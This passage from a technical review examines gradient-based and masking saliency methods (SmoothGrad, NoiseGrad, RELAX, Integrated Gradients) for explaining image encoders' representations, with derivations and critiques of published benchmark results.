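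The soft switch makes the map more stable. A small change in the input can change a raw gradient map abruptly, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this instability as one of the main reasons for averaging methods. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) state that if the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, the smoothed gradient changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input. The constant should be larger, because two ReLU units can compute $|x|$, whose gradient jumps from $-1$ to 1 at zero, and there the smoothed gradient rises at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$, above the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. A limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma \approx 0.80\,G/\sigma$ does hold, and like theirs it does not depend on the number of pixels.

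Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. For a fully black pixel, which is at the bottom of the range, this happens to half of the noisy values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add their own noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and measures the share of this noise at up to 12.6%. Clipping the values back into range would prevent this, but the noise would no longer be symmetric and the blur would no longer be Gaussian.

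### Two averages in either order

Equation 16 averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and over latent dimensions. Because both are plain averages, we get the same result whether we smooth the map of each latent dimension and then average the maps, or average the dimensions first and then smooth. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that the smoothed gradient of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their smoothed gradients.

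For a ResNet-50 and 50 noisy copies, computing the equation as written takes 102,400 backward passes, but setting every entry of the seed vector to $1/D$ gives the same map with 50.

It also means that noise can't repair the mean-gradient map. Smoothing removes variation between nearby inputs, but the mean-gradient map misses features because the latent dimensions cancel each other at the same input. In the two-unit encoder from earlier, the first input drops out of the mean activation, so its smoothed score is zero at every noise level. In larger encoders, noise may disturb the cancellation where it switches units on or off, but nothing guarantees that it will. In the RELAX experiments, smoothing barely changed the localisation scores of the two encoders trained without labels. This is consistent with cancellation, but it would also happen if the noise were too weak to have an effect.

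The order of the averages matters once a nonlinear step, such as the clipping in Guided Backpropagation, comes between them. Smilkov and colleagues also smoothed guided maps and found the result more coherent. Doing this for a representation means choosing, for every noisy copy, whether to clip before or after averaging the latent dimensions. The resulting average is not the gradient of a blurred encoder, because a guided map is not a gradient.

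### Should the reference move with the noise?

With a class score, the seed vector is the same for every noisy copy. The self-weighted target of Crabbé and van der Schaar takes its seed vector from the representation, which changes with the noise. We can hold the reference at $f(x)$, the representation of the clean image, or recompute it for each copy. The two averages are

$$\text{held: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x+\xi)^T\bigr]\, f(x), \qquad \text{recomputed: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x+\xi)^T f(x+\xi)\bigr].$$

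The held version is the gradient of $f(x)^T f_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ at $\tilde{x} = x$, so it compares the blurred encoder with the clean representation. For the recomputed version, recall that $J^T f$ is the gradient of half the squared length of the representation. Its average is therefore

$$\nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|f(x+\xi)\|^2 = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\|f_\sigma(x)\|^2 + \sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f_d(x+\xi)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

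The variance term is a side effect that lets a pixel score highly in the recomputed map because it makes the representation more sensitive to noise, even if it hardly affects the length of the blurred representation.

For the one-unit encoder at $x = 0.9$, the clean representation is zero, so the held map is also zero, while the recomputed map is 0.04. At $x = 1.1$, the held map is 0.07 and the recomputed map is 0.14. With the held reference, a latent dimension that is zero for the clean image has no weight, however often the noise makes it nonzero.

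Holding the reference fixed across the noisy copies matches the definition of the self-weighted target. A programmer can accidentally recompute the reference for each copy by passing the copies to a function that computes its own. Both versions give the same map when we rotate or reflect the latent axes, so that test can't distinguish them, but comparing their maps on a few images can. If the encoder normalises its output, the difference is obvious because recomputing the reference makes every gradient exactly zero.

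### Why the cosine map almost vanishes

Holding the reference fixed still does not give a useful map for a normalised encoder. The target is the cosine between the clean representation and that of the noisy copy. The plain gradient is zero because the cosine has its maximum at the clean image. Noise moves each copy off the maximum, so the individual gradients are not zero, but for small noise they nearly cancel when averaged.

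To see why, write $H = J_u^T J_u$, with $J_u$ again the Jacobian of the normalised encoder. By the earlier approximation, a small change $\delta$ in the input lowers the cosine to about $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, so its gradient at the changed input is about $-H\delta$. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-H\xi] = -H\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] = 0.$$

Each noisy copy gives a gradient pointing back towards the clean image, and the copy on the opposite side gives the opposite gradient. What remains comes from higher-order terms and is proportional to $\sigma^2$, while the individual gradients are proportional to $\sigma$. If we square the gradients before averaging, they can't cancel:

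$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(H\xi)_i^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 \sum_{j} H_{ij}^2.$$

For the two-unit encoder at $x = (2, 1.5)$,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & -1.92 \\ -1.92 & 2.56 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the average gradient is about $(-0.0007, 0.0012)$, while the root of the average squared gradient is $(0.024, 0.032)$. An average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.003 for the first input and 0.005 for the second, several times the values being estimated. In practice, the map would therefore show sampling error instead of looking blank. A second run with fresh noise would give a different picture, so running the calculation twice is an easy way to catch the problem.

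A more general version of the argument holds for noise of any size. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, split a function into an even part, which has the same value at $x + \delta$ and $x - \delta$, and an odd part, which has opposite values there. Symmetric noise removes the even part from the averaged gradient, which they regard as a defect of gradient averaging in general. For most targets the loss is limited, because a pixel's first-order effect belongs to the odd part. But the cosine has no first-order effect at $x$, and its leading term is even. With 10% or 20% noise, the remaining odd part could be large enough to see, but it would show only that adding some pattern to the image preserves the representation better than subtracting it.

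The averaged squares do give a map, but it doesn't exactly show the rate at which each pixel turns the representation. For pixel $i$, that rate is $\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, the root of summed squares after normalisation. The averaged squares also include the other entries in row $i$ of $H$, so a pixel scores higher if many other pixels turn the representation in the same or the opposite direction. None of this affects the cosine to a different image, or to a chosen group of images, because that target generally has a nonzero gradient at $x$.

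### Squares and variances

Other researchers had already tried squaring the gradients for classifiers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes taking the square or the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies as further ways to reduce noise. If $g$ is the gradient of one pixel in a random noisy copy, the three quantities satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}[g] + \mathbb{E}[g]^2.$$

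For the unit $\max(x-1, 0)$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, they are:

| Input | Plain gradient | Average | Average square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.9$ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| $x = 1.1$ | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| $x = 2$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At $x = 2$ the gradient is the same in every noisy copy, so its variance is zero even though the unit depends fully on its input there. A variance map therefore marks pixels whose influence changes between nearby inputs and leaves out those with a steady effect. With the cosine target, the average gradient is close to zero, so the variance nearly equals the average squared gradient.

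For a representation, squaring prevents cancellation between latent dimensions only if we square before combining them. This leads to the root-of-squares map from earlier, averaged over noise, and with random seed vectors it needs no more computation than ordinary SmoothGrad. If we draw a new random seed vector $v$ for each noisy copy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(J(x+\xi)^T v)_i^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_i(x+\xi)^2\bigr],$$

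where $Q_i$ is again the length of column $i$ of the Jacobian, so the same 50 passes average over both the noise and the latent dimensions. Differences between noisy copies add to the sampling error that the random seed vectors already cause.

### Fitting a line instead of differentiating

SmoothGrad has a close relative that uses no gradients. LIME, a well-known explanation method, evaluates a model at many altered versions of an input and fits a simple model to the results. Agarwal and colleagues study a version for continuous features, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise and fits a linear function by least squares. They prove that with enough samples its weights equal the SmoothGrad map. Both converge to

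$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\xi,\, t(x+\xi)\bigr).$$

A pixel's smoothed score measures how strongly the target rises and falls with the noise in that pixel. This means we could, in principle, explain an encoder that we can run but not differentiate. Each run returns the whole representation, so the same runs would give the scores for every latent dimension.

A linear fit is hard to use on images because they have so many pixels. With 150,528 unknown weights, it needs at least that many noisy images to have a unique solution, whereas SmoothGrad gets a derivative for every pixel from each backward pass. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree, but their data had at most 15 features.

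The covariance formula also helps explain why RELAX works with the cosine when SmoothGrad doesn't. With $s$ for the similarity, we can rewrite its score for a pixel as

$$\mathbb{E}[s\,M_{ij}] = \mathrm{Cov}(s, M_{ij}) + \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M_{ij}].$$

The last term is about the same for every pixel, so a covariance distinguishes the pixels, as in SmoothGrad. But with Gaussian noise, which is symmetric around the image, this covariance vanishes to leading order because a change and its opposite lower the cosine similarity equally. A mask can only darken a pixel or leave it unchanged, so when it hides something the encoder uses, the similarity tends to fall and no opposite change cancels the effect.

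### How much noise?

The noise level determines which function the map explains, and it can change the ranking of pixels. Take the target $\max(x_1 - 1, 0) + 0.4\,x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.9$. The first input scores 0 without noise, 0.31 with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.42 with $\sigma = 0.5$, while the second always scores 0.4, so the order reverses at the highest noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues show how much the maps of a ResNet-50 classifier vary with these settings, and warn against adjusting the settings until a map looks as expected.

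They explain the effect in terms of frequencies. Suppose the target varies with a pixel's value as a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. Differentiating multiplies the wave's amplitude by $2\pi\omega$, which exaggerates fast variation, while averaging over the noise multiplies it by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which suppresses fast variation. The combination favours intermediate frequencies, most strongly at a wavelength of $2\pi\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 10% of the pixel range, that wavelength is about 63% of the range.

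Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients and derive a similar filter for them, but the formula can't be exact as printed. It depends only on the power spectra of the model and the noise, which don't change with the pixel's value, so it would give the unit in the table above the same score at 0.9 and 1.1. Squaring also keeps fast variation that a signed average would remove. They choose $\sigma$ by maximising $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the average squared gradient. This rule needs no labels and could also apply to encoders, but its justification depends on that formula, so it would need separate testing on them.

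*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes a trade-off in which stronger smoothing makes maps more stable against the randomness of training but moves them further from the original gradient. Mean-gradient maps can be expected to gain only part of this stability, because if two training runs produce the same representation in rotated axes, their mean-gradient maps differ at every noise level.

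People who smooth gradients inside networks have mostly kept close to the original settings. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied SmoothGrad to the last hidden layer of networks trained to play games and control simulated bodies, with 20 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$. They used it to check results from layer-wise relevance propagation, where they weight each neuron's map by the neuron's relevance to the network's output. An encoder without an output has no such weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) smooths a score for how a training image influences the model on a test image, adding the noise to the training image. It uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies, based partly on its own trials and partly on the advice of Smilkov and colleagues.

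That advice may not suit encoders. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) observe that 10% to 20% noise significantly lowers a classifier's accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies cross the boundary between two classes, where the score changes fastest. An encoder has no class boundaries, so a more relevant check would be to measure how far the noise moves the representation, for example as the average cosine similarity between its clean and noisy versions, and report this with the map.

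### Noise in the weights

NoiseGrad, by Bykov and colleagues, applies this idea to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes a map, and averages the maps from many such noisy networks. FusionGrad also adds noise to the image, so the recommended 10 noisy networks and 10 noisy images require 100 maps.

The main test used 256 pictures of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, so the relevant pixels were known. The localisation score rose from 0.73 for the plain gradient to 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and to 0.84 for the two combined. Faithfulness, the degree to which marked pixels affect the classifier, rose much less, from 0.341 to 0.347 with SmoothGrad, 0.364 with NoiseGrad and 0.370 with both. The faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Adding noise therefore made the maps cover the digits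 better, but it is much less clear that the maps described the classifier better.

They increase the weight noise until accuracy has lost about 5% of its margin over guessing. An encoder has no accuracy of its own, so its user would need a labelled test. With the linear classifier on SimCLR representations mentioned earlier, ImageNet accuracy would drop from 70.0% to about 66.5%. Without labels, the user could again use the shift in the representation instead, but nobody has shown which shift corresponds to a good map.

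Weight noise does not solve the problems specific to representations either. In the two-unit encoder, the last-layer weights that connect the first input to the two latent dimensions still average to 1 and $-1$, so that input's mean-gradient score stays at zero. The cosine target also fails. If each disturbed encoder computes its own reference, every gradient is zero. If the reference comes from the original encoder, the gradients cancel to first order, as they do with image noise.

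## Do the adapted maps find the input features that the encoder uses?

The two-unit examples show how each gradient map can fail, but not how much these failures matter in trained encoders. Most experiments that test this compare the maps with outlines that people drew around objects, and RELAX clearly beats the gradient maps on that measure. Fewer experiments look at how the explained network itself responds. In those experiments, the plain gradient still does badly, but RELAX also does worse than Integrated Gradients in the only test that compares the two.

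### RELAX and its uncertainty filter

RELAX hides random parts of an image and gives a pixel a high score if the representation stays similar when that pixel is visible. To make a mask, Wickstrøm and colleagues draw a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly and crop it to the size of the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell is about 32 pixels wide, so the map of scores is smooth and fairly coarse.

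The formula given earlier averages $s M_{ij}$ over the masks, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $M_{ij}$ the visibility of the pixel. The algorithm used in the experiments also divides by the pixel's total visibility:

$$\hat{R}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n s_n M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}, \qquad \hat{U}_{ij} \approx \frac{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)\,\bigl(s_n - \hat{R}_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}.$$

The second quantity is RELAX's uncertainty for the pixel. If the similarity is 0.8 for every mask and half of the masks show the pixel, the uncertainty should be zero, and the algorithm returns zero. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.08 because, without the division, it measures the spread around 0.4 instead of 0.8.

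The division also affects how many masks RELAX needs. As noted earlier, the paper's bound doesn't support its claim that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with 99% probability, which the journal version repeats. The claim could well be true of the algorithm, and an appendix reports that the measured error on ten images was far below the bound. If the similarity averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the masks show a pixel, then with 99% probability 3,000 masks keep the error below about 0.007 with the division and 0.019 without it.

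The filtered version, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty exceeds the median for that image. In a photograph of two birds, this removes the bird in the background from the map. However, the uncertainty $\hat{U}_{ij}$ measures how much the similarity varies among masks that show the pixel, not doubt about whether the pixel matters. Using more masks does not remove this variation.

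The filter is also sensitive to its threshold. With the SimCLR encoder, lowering the threshold by 5% reduced one of the paper's scores, monotonicity, from 22.9 to 12.8. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing six settings on the same scores they report as their main results, which probably favours U-RELAX slightly.

### How well do the maps cover objects?

The main benchmark used three ResNet-50 encoders, one trained with labels, one with SimCLR and one with SwAV. Wickstrøm and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 photographs each from PASCAL VOC and COCO, where people have marked the objects. They merged all the marked objects in a photograph into one region, since a map of a representation doesn't belong to a particular class.

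One localisation score is the pointing game, the percentage of images in which the map's highest pixel falls inside this region. Another is the relevance rank, the percentage of the map's $k$ highest pixels that fall inside the region, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the region. The table gives both scores in that order for PASCAL VOC, from the journal version. All gradient-based maps in the table start from the mean-gradient target.

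| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82.8 / 59.5 | 75.9 / 53.6 | 76.3 / 53.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 79.5 / 54.6 | 75.9 / 53.4 | 76.4 / 53.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 82.9 / 59.8 | 73.3 / 53.0 | 75.8 / 53.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.1 / 51.9 | 48.2 / 47.2 | 51.5 / 48.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 / 60.2 | 57.0 / 50.7 | 58.6 / 50.9 |
| RELAX | 86.6 / 70.2 | 85.2 / 69.8 | 84.7 / 69.1 |
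| U-RELAX | 86.4 / 64.7 | 85.0 / 63.3 | 84.1 / 59.5 |

(Grad-CAM highlights image regions using a late layer's activations, normally weighted for one class. Here the weights are equal.)

RELAX has the highest score in every column. Its lead over the plain gradient in the pointing game is 3.8 points for the supervised encoder and 8 to 9 points for the other two. All the scores are lower on COCO, where RELAX scores 68.7 on SimCLR and the plain gradient scores 59.9. An earlier preprint by Wickstrøm and colleagues has the same numbers with the VOC and COCO headings swapped. The journal's headings are probably right, since Møller and colleagues also found higher RELAX scores on VOC than on COCO for all four of their encoders.

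Neither modification of the gradient helps consistently. SmoothGrad lowers the scores of the supervised encoder and leaves the others almost unchanged. Guided Backpropagation makes little difference except on SimCLR, where it lowers the pointing score by 2.6 points.

The paper reports three runs of each experiment, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for the RELAX scores in the table. The three runs use the same images, so these deviations measure only the randomness of the masks. With 1,000 images, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for a pointing score of 80%. The difference between 82.8 and 82.9 corresponds to one image. SmoothGrad also uses random noise, yet its reported standard deviation is 0.0 in every cell for these encoders, so the repeats may have reused the same noise.

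### A good score for covering the object

A localisation score is highest when the map covers the objects, whether or not the encoder uses them. If an encoder recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a correct map is likely to score badly, and a method that always marks the most prominent object would score better. This matters more for encoders trained without labels, because their training doesn't specify which part of a photograph is the subject.

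*HiLRP* reports that on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed bump in the middle of the picture gets a nearly perfect score in the pointing game and beats most real explanation methods in average precision, even though it doesn't depend on the image or the network. The RELAX benchmark has no such baseline. It also doesn't report what fraction of each picture the objects cover, which is the relevance rank a random map would get on average. Without that figure, it's hard to say how good a score of 53.6 is.

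The results also depend on the coarseness of the masks. In an appendix, Wickstrøm and colleagues replace the smooth masks with ones that remove square blocks. With a block size of 16, RELAX's relevance rank on VOC falls from 70.2 to 60.0 for the supervised encoder, from 69.8 to 56.8 for SimCLR and from 69.1 to 56.7 for SwAV. The plain gradient scores 59.5, 53.6 and 53.4, so most of RELAX's lead disappears, but it returns with a block size of 50.

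Small blocks may hide too little at a time to give reliable scores. Smooth maps may also fit object outlines better just because objects are solid regions, while gradient maps highlight edges and isolated pixels. Blurring the gradient maps to the resolution of RELAX before scoring them could separate the two explanations. A blurred map might cover objects better without adding any information about the encoder.

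Another appendix supports the choice of cosine similarity by comparing it with Euclidean distance on 100 images. For the supervised encoder, the pointing score on VOC falls from 85.0 to 31.7 with Euclidean distance, which the paper takes as a sign that the direction of a representation matters more than its length. But unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance gets smaller as two representations become more similar. If it went into the formula without a change of sign, the map would rank the least important pixels highest. The very low scores are consistent with such a mistake, so they are weak evidence that length is unimportant.

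The user study has the same limitation as the localisation scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed 13 people ten VOC images, each with six maps in random order, and asked them to choose one map per image.

| Map | Votes |
|---|---|
| RELAX | 79 |
| U-RELAX | 29 |
| Plain gradient | 9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 8 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 |
| Random noise | 1 |

RELAX and its filtered version received 108 of the 130 votes (83%), a clear preference even though the votes aren't independent and participants had to choose a map when they liked none of them. But participants were asked which map best matched how they would explain the important content of the image, and knowing what the encoder had used wouldn't have helped them answer. Some said they preferred RELAX because it marked whole objects instead of edges. The study shows which maps look sensible to people, and an accurate map of an encoder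 that relies on the background would probably look wrong to them.

### Faithfulness, but to which network?

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested faithfulness using monotonicity, the correlation between the size of a pixel's score and how uncertain a classifier's probability becomes when that pixel is unknown. An encoder has no class probabilities, so they used those from AlexNet, a separate image classifier. The table gives the correlations in per cent for 1,000 ImageNet images.

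| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 15.4 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.4 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.6 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| RELAX | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

With VGG13 as the classifier, RELAX scores 24.0 to 28.3 and the three gradient maps score 11.2 to 14.4. RELAX beats the gradient maps with either classifier, although Grad-CAM beats RELAX on the supervised encoder when AlexNet is the classifier.

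These numbers measure whether pixels that matter to one network also matter to another. Suppose SimCLR responds to the colour of a wall and AlexNet doesn't. A SimCLR map that correctly marks the wall would score lower than one that wrongly marks the cat in front of it. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the two networks use the same features, and we were supposed to learn from the maps whether they do.

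In a better test, Møller and colleagues explained the last embedding layer of a ResNet-50 classifier and measured monotonicity on that classifier's output. All the gradient-based methods used the self-weighted target of Crabbé and van der Schaar.

| Method | Monotonicity correlation |
|---|---|
| NEM-U | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.512 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.505 |
| RELAX | 0.463 |
| U-RELAX | 0.441 |
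| Plain gradient | 0.400 |

Gradient SHAP is a randomised variant of Integrated Gradients. NEM-U, Møller and colleagues' own method, trains a small network to produce, for each image, a mask that hides as much as possible while keeping the representation similar.

Unlike in the AlexNet test, Integrated Gradients beats RELAX here, and the uncertainty filter lowers RELAX's score on two of the three encoders instead of raising it. The different target may partly explain why Integrated Gradients now beats RELAX, since the RELAX benchmark computed Integrated Gradients from the mean-gradient target. The plain gradient ranks last.

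This test has its own mismatch, because a map of the whole representation includes features that don't affect the predicted class. Møller and colleagues also warn that comparing masks with pixel scores may be unfair. They tested only an encoder trained with labels and didn't include Guided Backpropagation or SmoothGrad.

### What happens when the marked pixels disappear?

One can avoid classifiers altogether by changing the input and watching the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar take the highest-ranked features, replace them with values from a baseline input $\bar{x}$ and measure the latent shift

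$$\bigl\|f(x) - f\bigl(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \bar{x}\bigr)\bigr\|,$$

where the mask $m$ is 0 for replaced features and 1 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. If the ranking is good, replacing the first few features should move the representation a long way.

The experiment used three encoders: one from an autoencoder that removes noise from handwritten digits, one from an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For every importance method tested, the shift rose steeply over the first features and then more slowly, and it was significantly larger than for features chosen at random. Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders.

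This is good evidence that the self-weighted target picks out features that affect the encoder. Beating a random choice is easy, though, especially for digits, where most of the image is empty. The test may also favor Integrated Gradients, because both measure importance relative to a baseline. With a black baseline, replacing a black pixel changes nothing. Integrated Gradients gives such a pixel a score of zero, but the plain gradient can rank it near the top and do worse on the test as a result.

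The test checks only the order of the features. In the two-unit encoder at $(2, 1.5)$, setting the first input to zero moves the representation by 2.83, and setting the second to zero moves it by 3.35. The mean-gradient map, $(0, 0.5)$, ranks the second input higher, so it passes even though it gives the first input no importance. A stricter test would compare the scores with the individual shifts. Here, multiplying each input by its root-of-squares score gives exactly these shifts, because the encoder stays on the same linear piece when either input is set to zero.

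Møller and colleagues also report an experiment relevant to the localisation scores. They applied their masks to VOC images and measured the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and masked images. Then they inverted the masks to keep the parts of each image that the original masks had hidden. The last column is the average value of the original mask, which is roughly the share of the image that it keeps.

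| Encoder | Mask | Inverted mask | Share kept by mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.87 | 0.82 | 25% |
| DINO | 0.93 | 0.68 | 39% |
| SwAV | 0.90 | 0.95 | 23% |
| SimCLR | 0.90 | 0.93 | 21% |

For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, hiding the region marked by the mask changes the representation much more than hiding the rest of the image, as intended. For SwAV and SimCLR, the rest of the image preserves the representation slightly better than the marked region does. Yet more than 70% of the total weight of these masks lies inside the object boxes, a higher share than for any other method in the comparison. A map can therefore match the objects well while marking a region that the encoder hardly needs.

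The comparison is somewhat uneven because the inverted masks keep much more of the picture. The masks are also soft, so a "hidden" object may only be darker and still recognisable. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat object coverage as proof that a map of a SimCLR or SwAV encoder is right.

### Inputs that the encoder has never seen

Every test that removes pixels produces unnatural images. Blacking out the pixels in the top 10% of a gradient map, for example, covers a photograph in dark specks. The representation may then change because the encoder reacts to the specks, not because it has lost information. Masking large regions has a different problem. SimCLR trains on crops, so its encoder may ignore the loss of a whole region but react strongly to scattered dots.

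Wickstrøm and colleagues checked the effect on RELAX by filling the hidden parts with random values that roughly match the distribution of pixels in the dataset. The supervised encoder's pointing score on VOC changed from 86.6 to 86.0, so the choice of filling hardly affects how well the maps cover objects. But both fillings are unnatural, and a localisation score doesn't measure whether either leads to a faithful map.

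For classifiers, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) dealt with the problem by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a constant value, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on such images, a drop in accuracy can no longer come from unfamiliar dots. Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should lower accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

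The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the random ranking. Averaging the squared gradients of the noisy copies, or taking the variance of the gradients, did much better than random. These results are a strong argument against judging smoothed or guided maps by their appearance. They also support squaring gradients before averaging them, which an earlier section recommended to stop latent dimensions from cancelling.

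However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, so it tests the original one only indirectly. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the retrained classifier can learn to use those that remain. A map could correctly mark the edges that the original classifier relied on and still fail the test, because the retrained classifier doesn't need them. The pattern of removed pixels can also outline the object and so reveal the class.

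ROAR would be more complicated to apply to encoders because a newly trained encoder can have completely different latent axes, which makes the distance between its representation and the old one meaningless. The comparison would have to use a measure that doesn't depend on the axes, such as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each encoder's representation. But that classifier would need labels, and the test would then measure what one task needs from the representation.

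### Vision transformers

The gradient maps do much worse on vision transformers. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested a transformer trained with labels (ViT) and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table gives pointing scores on VOC.

| Method | ViT | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 46.2 | 28.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 45.3 | 29.6 |
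| Integrated Gradients | 65.2 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.2 | 63.3 |
| RELAX | 85.2 | 74.9 |

The target may partly explain this. As explained earlier, the layer normalisation at the end of most transformers leaves the mean-gradient map little to explain. Møller and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the self-weighted target, the plain gradient of their DINO transformer has a relevance rank of 56.5 on VOC, higher than for any of their three ResNet-50 encoders. With the mean-gradient target, the relevance rank on VOC is 59.5 for the supervised ResNet-50 but only 48.9 for ViT. The transformers were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Computing both maps for the same transformer would test the explanation directly.

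Some entries also look doubtful. For ViT, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient have the same six localisation scores, which is unlikely if the noise had any effect. The guided map should equal the plain gradient in a network without ReLU units, but its monotonicity is 4.7, compared with 14.2 for the plain gradient. The software may have handled signs or colour channels differently for these two methods.

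*HiLRP* compares 14 methods on 10 architectures, most of them recent kinds of vision transformer, and finds none of the earlier methods reliable on every architecture family. It explains class scores, so its ranking doesn't carry over directly to representations, but its criticism of the tests does. Modern transformers often give the same prediction after important regions are removed, and *HiLRP* finds that Faithfulness Correlation, a common test based on removing pixels, can't be told apart from noise on these models. A latent-shift test on a transformer could have the same weakness. *HiLRP* instead compares the share of a map's total that lies inside the object with the share of the image that the object covers, which at least corrects for object size.

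### Newer methods and the current ranking

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, drop the gradient and build maps from the raw activations of a convolutional network. They describe the maps as particularly effective for encoders trained without labels. There is a good reason why this can work for a ResNet-50, whose representation is the average of its last layer's activations over positions in the image. If $A_d(p)$ is the activation of channel $d$ at position $p$, and there are $P$ positions, then

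$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} h_d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\Bigl(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} A_d(p)\Bigr).$$

The average activation at each position is therefore exactly that position's share of the mean activation. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives a map of only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell's activation can depend on pixels far outside that cell.

The Grad-CAM baseline in the RELAX benchmark should give nearly the same map if it uses the same layer, because the derivative of the mean activation is then equal for every channel and position. Its pointing score on SimCLR was 57.0, compared with 75.9 for the plain gradient. This result is a reason for caution about activation maps, though they might do better with another layer or another way of combining the channels.

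Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) designed *REPEAT* to improve RELAX's uncertainty estimates. In their example, any score above 2 counts as important, so a pixel with a score of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 is almost certainly important, but RELAX would rate it as uncertain. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times and marks a pixel as important in each run if its score is above the average for the map. It weights each mark by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that run. The average of these weighted marks across the runs is the importance $\bar{p}$, and the uncertainty is $\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})$.

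Because of the weights, the uncertainty only partly reflects how much the runs disagree. A pixel with a weight of 0.6 that is above the threshold in all ten runs has $\bar{p} = 0.6$ and an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A pixel with the same weight that passes in only half of the runs has an uncertainty of 0.21, so the pixel on which every run agrees is rated less certain. The problem is smaller if the important pixels all have scores close to the maximum score.

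Wickstrøm and colleagues compare REPEAT with RELAX, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, using the self-weighted target for the gradient methods. REPEAT clearly does best in a check based on randomised weights. But this check scores the uncertainty estimates, not the maps, and both encoders in it were trained with labels. The check doesn't change the ranking of the gradient maps, but it gives the plain and guided maps the same score on the vision transformer, as one would expect if the guided rule had no ReLU units to act on.

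On the evidence so far, RELAX covers objects best among the methods that need no extra training, and the gradient maps are well behind. The plain, guided and smoothed versions do not rank in a consistent order. The plain gradient ranks below both RELAX and Integrated Gradients for faithfulness to the explained network, but the guided and smoothed versions have not been comparably tested.

The plain gradient's remaining advantage is speed. Møller and colleagues measured 0.007 seconds per image for it, compared with 0.072 for Integrated Gradients and 2.048 for RELAX. At that rate, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies would take about 0.35 seconds. Guided Backpropagation would take about 14 seconds, longer than RELAX, if it ran a separate pass for each of 2,048 latent dimensions, one after another.

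## Do the maps change when the encoder's weights are randomised?

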